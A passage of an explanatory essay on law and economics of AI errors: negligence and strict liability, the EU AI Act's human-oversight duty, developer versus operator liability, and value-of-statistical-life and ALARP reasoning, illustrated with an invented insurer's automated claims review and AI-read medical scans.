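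He finds two gaps in current law. First, negligence law compensates purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent might get nothing. He wants courts to widen the duty of care. Second, proving a developer's carelessness can be expensive even when the model's behaviour was outrageous, so he would let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction. That would make suing cheaper and raise s. But a jury shouldn't infer negligence from an ordinary error, because the insurer still leaves 4,600 errors a year uncorrected when its review rate is socially optimal.

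Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating their own risks and disclosing what they find. He therefore considers regulation before release urgent. An insurer has a similar reason to avoid testing how many errors its reviewers miss, since the results could become evidence against it.

### When users overrate the algorithm

In *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) model how liability affects both the manufacturer of an algorithm and its user. The manufacturer chooses the algorithm's quality and price. The user buys a prediction and can then make a mental effort, which courts cannot observe, to work out what a risky decision would gain. For instance, a doctor might consider whether a patient with a predicted disease would benefit from treatment.

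If the prediction favours the risky decision, the user makes the effort only if it costs no more than

(1 − a)(1 − v)(αh − vw)

where a is the accuracy the user believes the algorithm has, α is the share of the harm the user pays for, h is the harm, and v is the chance that the risky decision gains the user w. Take a harm of $1,500, a 50% chance of gaining $1,000, and a user who pays for all the harm. A user who knows that the algorithm is right 90% of the time will make an effort that costs up to $50. One who believes it is right 99% of the time will stop at $5. A user who pays for a third of the harm or less makes no effort at all.

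If users judged an algorithm's accuracy correctly, they could bear all the liability, because they would pay less for a worse algorithm and the manufacturer would have the right incentive to improve it. When users overrate the algorithm, they pay too much for it, and the manufacturer invests too little in quality. Making the manufacturer pay for all harm removes the user's reason to make an effort. Dividing the liability is a compromise that improves quality while keeping the user attentive.

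A negligence rule generally does better in the model. The manufacturer pays for all the harm if quality is below the legal standard, and the user pays otherwise. The manufacturer therefore meets the standard, and the user still has a reason to think. Obidzinski and Oytana concede that courts may struggle to find the right standard or to measure quality. If the standard is too low, the algorithm will be poor and overconfident users won't fully notice. If it is too high, the manufacturer may ignore it and accept liability, and users will stop making an effort.

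In the insurer's case, this suggests holding the software supplier to a quality standard and making the insurer liable for errors once the supplier has met it. The effort in the model isn't quite the same as claims review, though, because it reveals the gain from a decision rather than whether the prediction is wrong.

### Objections to balancing costs against harm

Richard Posner and others in law and economics defend the formula both as a description of how courts decide and as a good rule, as Jotwell's *Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both* explains. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, disputes the description, arguing that even Posner and Frank Easterbrook, both appeals judges sympathetic to the formula, never managed to resolve a negligence issue with it. This is a serious objection to the claim that courts calculate, but courts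 could still reach similar results by intuition.

The main moral objection draws on Kant, who held that nobody may use other people merely as a means. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), explains that on the strictest version of this view, it is unreasonable to impose a significant risk on people without their consent, however much it would cost to avoid. Whether a low-risk claim needs review would then depend on whether a one-in-600 chance of error is significant and whether policyholders have accepted it, even if review costs $5 and prevents only $1.50 of loss. Softer versions give the cost some weight.

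Atiq (2026), in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, questions why a court should add up everyone's burdens and compare them with everyone's losses, when there are other ways to compare interests. One alternative is to compare the burdens and losses of individuals. No policyholder would pay more than a few dollars for review of low-risk decisions, while that review might save a patient thousands by preventing a wrongful refusal.

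The individual and total comparisons can disagree when the costs and the risks fall on different people, as when shareholders keep the savings or most of the errors fall on patients with one rare disease. If every policyholder faces the same risk and pays for review through premiums, each would be better off keeping the $5 than spending it on $1.50 of protection. The two comparisons then agree, at least before anyone knows whose claim will go wrong.

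### How jurors judge a firm that did the sums

Jurors usually decide what counts as reasonable, and they don't have to use the formula. Jaeger ran five experiments in which 1,046 laypeople read simple cases with full information about B, P and L. Participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution was worth its cost, as the formula implies. But they were also harsher when the risk was higher, particularly when harm was more probable, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. This effect of risk persisted even when participants learned what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

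If jurors judge review the same way, they will be more lenient about rare disasters than about common small errors with the same expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $1,500 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $150,000 both have an expected loss of $15, but jurors would judge skipping a check on the first more harshly. That would weaken the incentive to guard against the few errors that can cause most of the harm.

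A firm that writes down its cost-benefit calculation may weaken its position before a jury. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases about a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement because it cost too much for the lives it would save. The analysis didn't protect the company, and jurors tended to award higher punitive damages when it had used a higher value for a life, perhaps because they used that figure as a starting point. A memo showing that low-risk review isn't worth $5 would be good evidence of care under the Hand formula, but an insurer's lawyers might advise against writing it because a jury could hold it against the company.

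Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whom jurors blame when an AI system is involved. Each of 199 American participants judged two of four invented accidents, such as a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% blamed the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

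In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Some of this happened because they increased everyone's share in proportion. When the researchers adjusted for that, the figure was 27%. Participants made their judgements alone, without discussing them as a jury would, and the study didn't test the Hand formula.

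Blaming the victim would weaken the insurer's incentive to review. If juries put 20% of the fault on policyholders and reduced damages to match, the share of victims who would have to sue would rise from 56% to 69%. Blaming the reviewer would matter less, because employers normally have to pay for their employees' negligence. The employee may still suffer, however. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, as Htin recounts.

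### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a duty of oversight in advance instead of waiting for a court to define one. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to

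- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop the system safely

Another provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use these systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

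The duty doesn't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The list includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention private insurers' decisions on claims, so the invented insurer's software may fall outside it.

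Htin objects that laws of this kind require a human presence without ensuring that the person can do the job. Article 14 addresses ability, including the danger of relying on the system too much, but it sets no minimum detection rate and generally doesn't set the share of decisions people must check. It has stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

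## Strict liability, the volume of decisions and losses firms cannot pay

An insurer that meets the negligence standard still leaves 4,600 errors a year uncorrected and owes nothing for them. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Both rules can lead the insurer to review the right claims, but they have different effects on how many claims it automates. Economists call the number of automated claims the activity level and distinguish it from the care a firm takes over each decision.

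### Care and activity

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell explained the difference using the example of driving. Under negligence, a driver who takes proper care isn't liable for accidents that happen anyway. That driver has no reason to count the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip, and so drives too much. A strictly liable driver pays for every accident, and so has reason both to drive carefully and to skip trips that aren't worth the expected harm.

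Suppose again that all losses from the insurer's errors fall on outsiders, and let g be what it saves by having software decide a claim instead of a clerk. For now, suppose also that clerks make no mistakes. Automating the claim benefits society if

g > rc + p(1 − rd)L

A strictly liable insurer pays for both review and the losses that remain, so it applies the same test as society, whereas an insurer that meets the negligence standard pays only for review.

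| Claims | Cost of review | Loss that remains | Saving needed under negligence | Saving needed under strict liability, and by society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk (not reviewed) | $0 | $2.50 | above $0 | above $2.50 |
| Medium-risk (reviewed) | $5 | $6 | above $5 | above $11 |
| High-risk (reviewed) | $5 | $36 | above $5 | above $41 |

Under negligence, the insurer would automate a high-risk claim to save $6, although this would cost outsiders $36 on average.

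A court could in principle treat automating too much as negligent, but it would have to know how much each additional automated claim was worth to the insurer. In practice, according to *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, courts may ask whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the driver's mileage was socially desirable. The article's main argument is that a negligence rule can also lead firms to do too little of an activity. Suppose a testing programme costs $1 million a year and prevents $1.20 of harm per automated claim. An insurer that automates 1,000,000 claims would be negligent without the programme, because it would prevent $1.2 million of harm. At 800,000 claims it would prevent only $960,000, so the insurer could avoid paying for it, without being negligent, by automating less.

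Shavell's result changes when the victims are the firm's own customers, as policyholders are. If they knew the insurer's errors would cost them an average of $6.90 per claim, they would count that as part of the price of the policy, and the insurer would lose business if it automated too much. But few policyholders can know this. If they know only the average for all insurers, no single insurer gains customers by making fewer errors. Under strict liability, customers' beliefs don't matter because the insurer compensates them. The exception is harm that money can't compensate for, such as a death after a refused treatment.

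American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts the first requirement but argues against the second because it exempts common activities, however dangerous they are. Automated claims handling is common, since most of the American health insurers that regulators surveyed use AI. Contract law already makes an insurer pay a bill it wrongly refused, even if it was careful, but patients often find it much harder to get compensation for damage to their health.

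### When automation gets cheaper and checking doesn't

Suppose clerks still decide another 200,000 high-risk claims because automating them would save only $3 each, less than the cost of a review. If software gets cheaper and the saving rises to $20, an insurer under the negligence rule will automate all of them and review every one. The insurer gains $3.0 million a year and outsiders lose $7.2 million, so society is $4.2 million worse off even though the insurer fully meets the court's standard of care.

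Catalini, Hui and Wu model a similar problem in the wider economy. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the cost of automation falls sharply in their model, while the cost of human checking levels off because people have limited time and attention. AI agents then complete tasks faster than people can audit them. Firms have a growing incentive to release unchecked work, and others bear much of the resulting risk.

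The researchers assume that checking stays expensive and don't test this with data. A cheap AI reviewer might lower the cost, even if it misses some of the same errors as the software. But cheaper checking would do little about excessive volume, because the incentive to automate too much depends mainly on how many errors reviewers miss. If a review cost $2.50 instead of $5, a reviewed high-risk claim would still leave $36 of expected loss. If reviewers caught 90% of errors instead of 60%, only $9 would remain.

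### Victims who never sue

Strict liability makes a firm count the remaining harm only if victims can trace it to the firm and seek compensation. If only 30% do, a strictly liable insurer expects to pay $450 per error. It still reviews high-risk claims but not medium-risk ones, because each $5 review of a medium-risk claim saves it only $2.70. It would review those too only if more than 56% of victims sought compensation. A negligence rule that makes a careless insurer pay for all its errors does better here, because it lowers that threshold to 16%. However, strict liability makes the insurer count at least $10.80 of the $36 in harm that remains on a high-risk claim, while a careful insurer counts none of it under negligence.

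Raising damages is the usual remedy. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, in *Punitive Damages* (1998), argue that a court should multiply the harm by

1 / (the chance that the injurer has to pay)

If one victim in twenty seeks compensation, damages of $30,000 for a $1,500 loss, a multiplier of 20, make the insurer expect to pay the full $1,500. But the prospect of $30,000 would lead more people to seek compensation. If every victim did and the multiplier stayed at 20, automating a high-risk claim would cost the insurer $720 in expected damages, and it would stop automating these claims even where automation is very useful.

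American law also limits the multiplier. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a case about an insurer's bad faith, the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages should seldom exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation. Courts generally award punitive damages for outrageous conduct, not because few victims sue.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, apply the same arithmetic inside a firm. An employee who approves faulty AI output should face a fine that, multiplied by the chance of an audit, equals the damage. The employee then puts as much effort into checking as society would want. The proof holds only if the firm can collect the fine. If the firm audited 5% of claims, a reviewer would owe $30,000 for each detected mistake, which few could pay.

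### Losses larger than the firm

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that injurers who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. A firm worth $100 million that causes a $500 million loss can pay only $100 million before it goes bankrupt, so it counts only a fifth of that loss when deciding how much care to take. Losses larger than a firm can pay are more likely when losses are heavy-tailed and when many decisions share a fault.

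Suppose the chance of that loss is 1% a year and a $3 million safety system would reduce it to 0.2%. The system would save society $4 million a year on average but save the firm only $800,000, so a strictly liable firm wouldn't buy it, even if the price fell to $900,000. Under negligence, the firm would owe nothing once it had the system, so it would pay $900,000 to avoid its whole expected loss of $1 million.

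Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance. Full coverage would cost at least $5 million a year, but removing the risk is worth only $1 million to the firm. The law could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer could see how carefully the firm checked its decisions and set the premium accordingly, the firm would have an incentive to take proper care. If the insurer couldn't see this, the firm might take even less care, because it would no longer have its own $100 million at stake.

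Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes charging firms for disasters that nearly happen. When an AI system causes harm the company can pay for, but could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose such an incident has a 20% chance of happening each year. Adding $20 million in damages per incident would make the firm account for the $4 million a year in expected losses that it otherwise ignores, and a firm worth $100 million could pay the damages. The proposal works only if systems that could cause disasters also cause smaller harms that reach a court, and if the court can estimate how close the firm came to catastrophe.

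### Careful victims and careless clerks

Policyholders can prevent some errors themselves. Suppose gathering complete medical records takes $10 worth of a patient's time and halves the chance of an error on a high-risk claim. The expected loss remaining after review then falls from $36 to $18, so the effort is worthwhile. But if the insurer fully compensates the patient for any mistake, the patient has no financial reason to gather the records.

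A defence of contributory negligence restores victims' incentive to take care by denying compensation to those who were careless. But victims who take proper care then ignore the remaining risk when deciding how much to do. In Shavell's driving example, pedestrians cross the road carefully but walk too much. He proves that no rule based only on each side's care and the harm done can get both sides' care and activity levels right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. The better rule depends on whose activity level matters more. An insurer can automate a million more decisions, whereas a patient files a few claims a year, so strict liability with this defence seems better for automated claims.

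Strict liability for software can also lead a firm to choose a worse alternative. The example so far has assumed that clerks never err. Suppose instead that a clerk leaves an expected loss of $50 on a high-risk claim and reviewed software leaves $36. Automation then prevents $14 of harm, so society would want it even if the software, excluding review, cost up to $9 more than the clerk. But if the insurer owes damages for the software's errors and not the clerk's, it counts the $36 and ignores the $50. The same liability rule should therefore apply to both. Strict liability can also discourage useful automation if a firm pays for all the harm but captures only some of the benefit, for instance because patients get faster decisions without paying more.

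### Whether the developer or the operator should pay

If the insurer buys its software, the law also has to divide liability between the supplier and the insurer. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who asks an AI whether to choose a risky option that might harm a third party. With probability ρ the AI is reliable and its answer is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the answer, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can invest in making the AI more reliable, but buyers can't see how much it has invested.

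If the expert is liable, she bears all the costs of a wrong decision and checks whenever society would want her to. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because buyers won't pay for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it keeps investing until a further unit of reliability costs

qH/2

when the expert doesn't check, where q is the chance that the risky option is harmful and H is the harm. When the expert does check, the limit is (1 − m)qH/2. Better checking can therefore make the AI worse. If m rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the developer's incentive to invest halves.

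Making the developer liable also changes when the expert checks. Suppose the risky option earns her $4,000, but in 30% of cases it does $20,000 of harm to someone else and $20,000 of damage to her reputation. A check costs $200 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. By the paper's formulas, a liable expert checks favourable answers until the AI is about 96% reliable, which is also the best threshold for society. If the developer is liable instead, the expert bears only the damage to her reputation and stops checking once the AI is about 83% reliable.

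A small improvement in the technology can then do harm. If reliability rises from 83% to 84%, the expert stops checking, and the average net benefit to society falls from about $2,050 to $1,710 a case. If she cared less about her reputation, she might never check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only when it leads to checking that is worth its cost. Once the AI is so reliable that nobody needs to check it, developer liability is better because it encourages further improvement.

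This theoretical result depends on buyers being unable to observe a system's reliability. When they can observe it, the developer can charge more for a more reliable system, and operator liability produces both the right investment and the right amount of checking. An insurer that reviews a random sample of claims can measure its software's error rate and write it into the contract, so it is closer to this case than a doctor who subscribes to a chatbot is.

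De Chiara and colleagues also consider making operators liable unless they check, in which case the developer pays. This leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift liability. On a medium-risk claim, a $5 review would relieve the insurer of $15 in expected damages, even if the reviewer never caught anything. Splitting the damages gives each side only part of the incentive. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024), the manufacturer decides how many situations its AI can handle without a person. Giving the manufacturer a larger share of liability can make it invest more, but may slow the spread of a technology that outperforms its users.

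### Charging more than the harm, or testing first

In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua study how much autonomy a firm gives its products, such as self-driving cars, when some disasters would be too large for it to pay for. They find that making firms pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and make society better off, even if it discourages research. Suppose an automated insurance claim carries $2.50 of ordinary expected loss and another $1 from disasters for which nobody could collect damages. Setting damages at 1.4 times the ordinary loss would make the insurer count all $3.50 when it decides how much to automate.

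The surcharge doesn't reward research that makes disasters rarer but leaves ordinary errors unchanged, because the insurer's damages stay the same. Chen and Hua find that liability can't achieve full efficiency in that case and that regulations limiting extreme risk can do better.

Strict liability may also fail to deter a firm that can pay for harm but expects little of it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who expects less harm than the rest of society does. Suppose a new claims system saves $4 a claim on 1,000,000 claims. The developer expects $1 of harm per claim and the regulator expects $10. Even if the developer must pay for all the harm, it expects to make $3 million and releases the system. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $6 million. The regulator could instead charge for the expected harm in advance, but it would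 have to know the developer's beliefs to set the right charge, and developers would pretend to expect more harm in order to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator can do better by limiting the first release to a test group and then approving or withdrawing the system. In their model, a test on μ users reveals new information with probability

(μ/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α, which is below 1, determines how quickly small tests become informative. Suppose κ is 10,000, α is 0.5, and the regulator sees only a 2% chance that the developer is right. The best test covers 2,500 claims. By the regulator's estimate, it costs $15,000 and has a 50% chance of settling the question. If the developer is right, release gains $3 million, so the test is worth $30,000 on average.

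The method works only if the harm appears during the test and the regulator can still withdraw the system afterwards. A test lasting a few months would miss errors that take years to surface. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator who is too pessimistic may restrict a system that should have gone straight into use. They cite the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing to test this way.

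### The law in late 2026

The European Union has moved towards developer liability with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software and AI systems as products and holds producers liable without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must still prove that the product was defective, although courts can presume a defect in some technically difficult cases. Software that is as safe as people are entitled to expect isn't defective, so its errors may still leave many victims without compensation. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. A patient whose only loss was a bill they had to pay because coverage was wrongly refused would have to rely on other law.

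The proposed AI Liability Directive would have introduced what De Chiara and colleagues describe as a presumption of fault for AI operators. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so claims against firms that use AI still depend largely on national law.

In the United States, Colorado's SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers insurance decisions that automated technology materially influences, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The law firm Finnegan explains that in discrimination cases, courts divide liability between developer and operator by relative fault. The developer is liable only if the operator used the system as intended. Because the rule applies only to discrimination, it would not cover an insurer whose software wrongly refused claims at random.

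Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* notes that the new law omits the duty of reasonable care that was in the act it replaces. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then. Draft rules came out in August 2026.

The Colorado law also voids contracts that protect a party from liability for its own part in a discriminatory decision. Contracts can otherwise undo the division of liability a legislature chooses. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, says developers of the most advanced models routinely use contracts to shift liability onto firms that have little ability to test the models. Its proposed bill would treat these models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Other contracts shift liability to developers. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect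 paying customers from copyright lawsuits over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that this may be a way for a developer to commit itself to better quality.

Dividing fault among several parties can leave a victim without full compensation if one of them is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable party that has the money, but the Colorado law doesn't extend that rule beyond existing law. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would apply joint and several liability to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

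### Insurers that exclude AI

Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from companies' liability policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them. If exclusions become common, compulsory insurance will be harder to introduce, and firms with few assets will leave more victims unpaid. Firms that can pay will have a stronger reason to be careful, because they will bear the losses themselves.

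Mark Geistfeld, who leads an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI, thinks broad strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many scholars favour it because victims can rarely prove negligence when nobody can explain an AI system's decision. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) replies that many victims already have their own insurance, such as health cover. If the firm's liability insurance covers the same injury, customers pay for that cover twice, once in their own premiums and again in the price of the product. Strict liability benefits them only if the added safety is worth more than the added cost of insurance.

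For the invented insurer, the costs could easily exceed the gain. Suppose strict liability's only effect were to stop the insurer from automating 20,000 high-risk claims, which had saved it $10 each. Society would gain $620,000 a year, but the insurer would also have to compensate victims for the remaining $6.18 million of harm. If lawyers, administration and duplicated insurance added more than about ten cents to each dollar of compensation, the gain would disappear.

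Duplicated cover is less of a problem when a health insurer wrongly refuses a medical bill, because the patient usually has no second policy to pay it. Geistfeld's argument is stronger when a self-driving car injures someone whose health insurance already pays for the treatment.

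## Safety regulation and the value of a statistical life

The break-even rule requires a severity (L). An insurer can look up the size of a bill it wrongly refused to pay, but if an AI system misses a tumour on a scan and the patient dies, the loss has no recorded monetary value. Governments have the same problem when they decide whether a crash barrier is worth building. Many use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one death.

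Suppose a barrier would lower the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, and each of them would pay $142 for it. The barrier would prevent one death on average, though nobody can know whose. Together the people would pay $14.2 million, which is their value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is a price for small risks spread over many people, and it doesn't imply that any of them would agree to die for that sum.

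American estimates come mostly from wages. If jobs with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death pay $1,420 more than otherwise similar jobs, workers are trading money for risk at $14.2 million per death. British estimates rely more on surveys that ask people what they would pay for greater safety. Neither method is precise. Dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways, and workers may misjudge the danger. In surveys, people tend to offer about the same sum for a small risk reduction as for one several times larger, so the estimate depends on which reduction the researcher asks about.

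### Official values in 2026

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, in an update that took effect on 20 March 2026. The method dates from the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which started from $9.1 million in 2012. The department has since raised the figure in line with prices and real incomes.

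Another American agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, adopted guidance in April 2024 that valued children's lives at twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach.

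The British government uses one common value of a statistical life, which it raises each year with inflation and real income growth, according to the answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*. The government publishes the number in a data book for transport planners. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, still lists an older figure of £1,336,800, at 2003 prices, in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 80% since 2003, so that figure would be about £2.4 million today, before any allowance for higher incomes.

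### A scan that a radiologist could check

Suppose an AI system misses a serious finding in 1 of 10,000 scans, a tenth of those misses are fatal, and a radiologist who reviews the scan catches half of them. Each review then prevents

1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 5 deaths per million

If a review costs £25, reviewing a million scans would cost £25 million and save five lives, or £5 million per life. At £2 million per life, each review is worth only £10, so it fails the break-even rule. Even if the radiologist caught every miss, a review would be worth only £20.

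British safety law can give a different answer. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect employees and others "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually describe this as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. The greater the risk, the less weight the cost of those measures receives, according to the passage quoted in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators.

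Under that case, as HSE explains it, an employer can refuse a practicable measure only if its cost in money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In terms of review, the employer must check a decision unless

c > DF × pdL

where DF is the disproportion factor. The Hand formula gives cost and harm equal weight, so its factor is 1. With a factor of 3, the £10 benefit of a scan review counts as £30, and the hospital has to pay the £25.

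| Value of preventing a death | Value of one review | With a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| £1,336,800 (HSE, 2003 prices) | £6.68 | £20.05 |
| £2 million (round figure) | £10 | £30 |
| £2.4 million (HSE's figure plus inflation) | £12 | £36 |
| $14.2 million (US, 2025) | $71 | $213 |

A hospital that used the 2003 value without updating it would wrongly conclude that it could skip the review. At the American value, the review is worthwhile even without a factor, since £25 is well under $50 at recent exchange rates. Americans have higher incomes, but much of the gap between the two countries' values probably comes from differences in how they are estimated.

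The timing of the deaths can also change the answer. In its 2003 figures, HSE allows employers to discount future health benefits by at most 1.5% a year and requires them to discount future costs by at least 3.5%. If patients died ten years after the missed finding, the £10 would shrink to £8.62 at the lower rate, which is still just enough when tripled. At 3.5% it would shrink to £7.09, which is too little even when tripled, so the hospital could refuse.

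The example borrows the logic of the law more than its practice, because health regulators rather than HSE usually oversee clinical care in Britain.

### Where the factors come from

No court has said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and HSE has no formula. The best-known numbers come from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station, in the 1980s. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones, according to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's current guide for its inspectors. Neither regulator gives data to support these numbers.

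HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening each year. Removing that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283, of which £6,684 is for preventing deaths. HSE considers it unlikely that this value would be multiplied by more than 10, so it might be reasonable for the company to spend up to about £93,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller multiple.

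The right factor depends on how much risk people already face. HSE (1988) set out guidelines on tolerable risk on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry. Regulators now sort risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and regulators don't normally press for more safety. Risks in between are tolerable if the employer has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable.

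These bands don't replace the legal duty. ONR points out that an employer may have done everything reasonably practicable and still run an unacceptable risk, or may run a tiny risk that it could cheaply reduce. ONR also doesn't consider whether an employer can afford a measure.

A patient who has one AI-read scan a year without review has a 1-in-100,000 yearly risk of dying from a missed finding, which is in the middle band. Locke's factor of 2 for low public risks would make the review worth £20, and the hospital could refuse it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) describes a nuclear industry practice of using a factor of 1 at the regulator's lower benchmark, one in a million, and 10 at its upper one, 1 in 10,000. The patient's risk is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, which suggests a factor of about 3. The hospital could not refuse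 the review under that factor, so two defensible readings of the same guidance lead to opposite decisions.

HSE also asks employers to test how sensitive their answer is to its inputs. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost less than three times the limit isn't a convincing reason to refuse. A hospital with that much uncertainty would have a strong case against review only if each review cost more than £90.

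### Arguments about the factor

Uncertainty is one reason to have a factor, since patients suffer if a hospital underestimates the risk. But the hospital may equally overestimate it, and HSE already asks for cautious inputs. A hospital that doubles its estimated miss rate to be safe and then applies a factor of 3 is in effect applying a factor of 6. Dread of particular diseases can also be double-counted. HSE already doubles the value of preventing a death from cancer, so if the factor is also meant to cover dread, it counts that dread a second time for a missed tumour. The case for a factor is stronger when severity is heavy-tailed, because most firms' records will then understate how severe the harm can be.

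Some people defend the factor as an allowance for the public's horror of disasters. UKOPA (2025) gives the example of the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which led to a public inquiry, damaged confidence in the railways and used a great deal of HSE's money and staff time. The VSL leaves out such effects, but estimating them separately would be more accurate than multiplying everything by 10. They hardly apply to scan errors that kill one patient at a time, though they would matter more if a faulty update missed hundreds of tumours.

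It is also unclear whether people value preventing a death in a disaster more highly than preventing a death in an accident that kills one person. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes surveyed people in London for *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995). Respondents valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more highly than preventing one on the roads, but the possibility of many deaths at once didn't seem to be the reason.

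A third argument, based on fairness, is that the law should lean towards the patient because a private clinic that skips the review keeps the £25 while the patient takes the risk. This is a good argument when the patient gets nothing in return, but it is weaker when patients pay for review themselves, through fees or taxes, because the VSL already reflects what they would pay for safety.

Applying the factor can lead to more deaths. Suppose a hospital with a fixed budget spends £25 million on reviewing a million scans, which saves five people. If it could save lives elsewhere for £2 million each, the same money would have saved twelve or thirteen. A clinic that would otherwise have paid the money to shareholders would not be giving up any treatment to fund the review. So a factor well above 1 is hard to defend for a public hospital, but easier to defend for a firm that keeps what it saves.

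### Britain reconsiders "gross"

The government appointed the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in 2025 to find ways to build nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. It concluded that the duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) had come to tighten safety requirements without ever relaxing them. In one case, a reactor designer added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, by contrast, saved about £94 million on a new building by arguing for proportionate protection against earthquakes.

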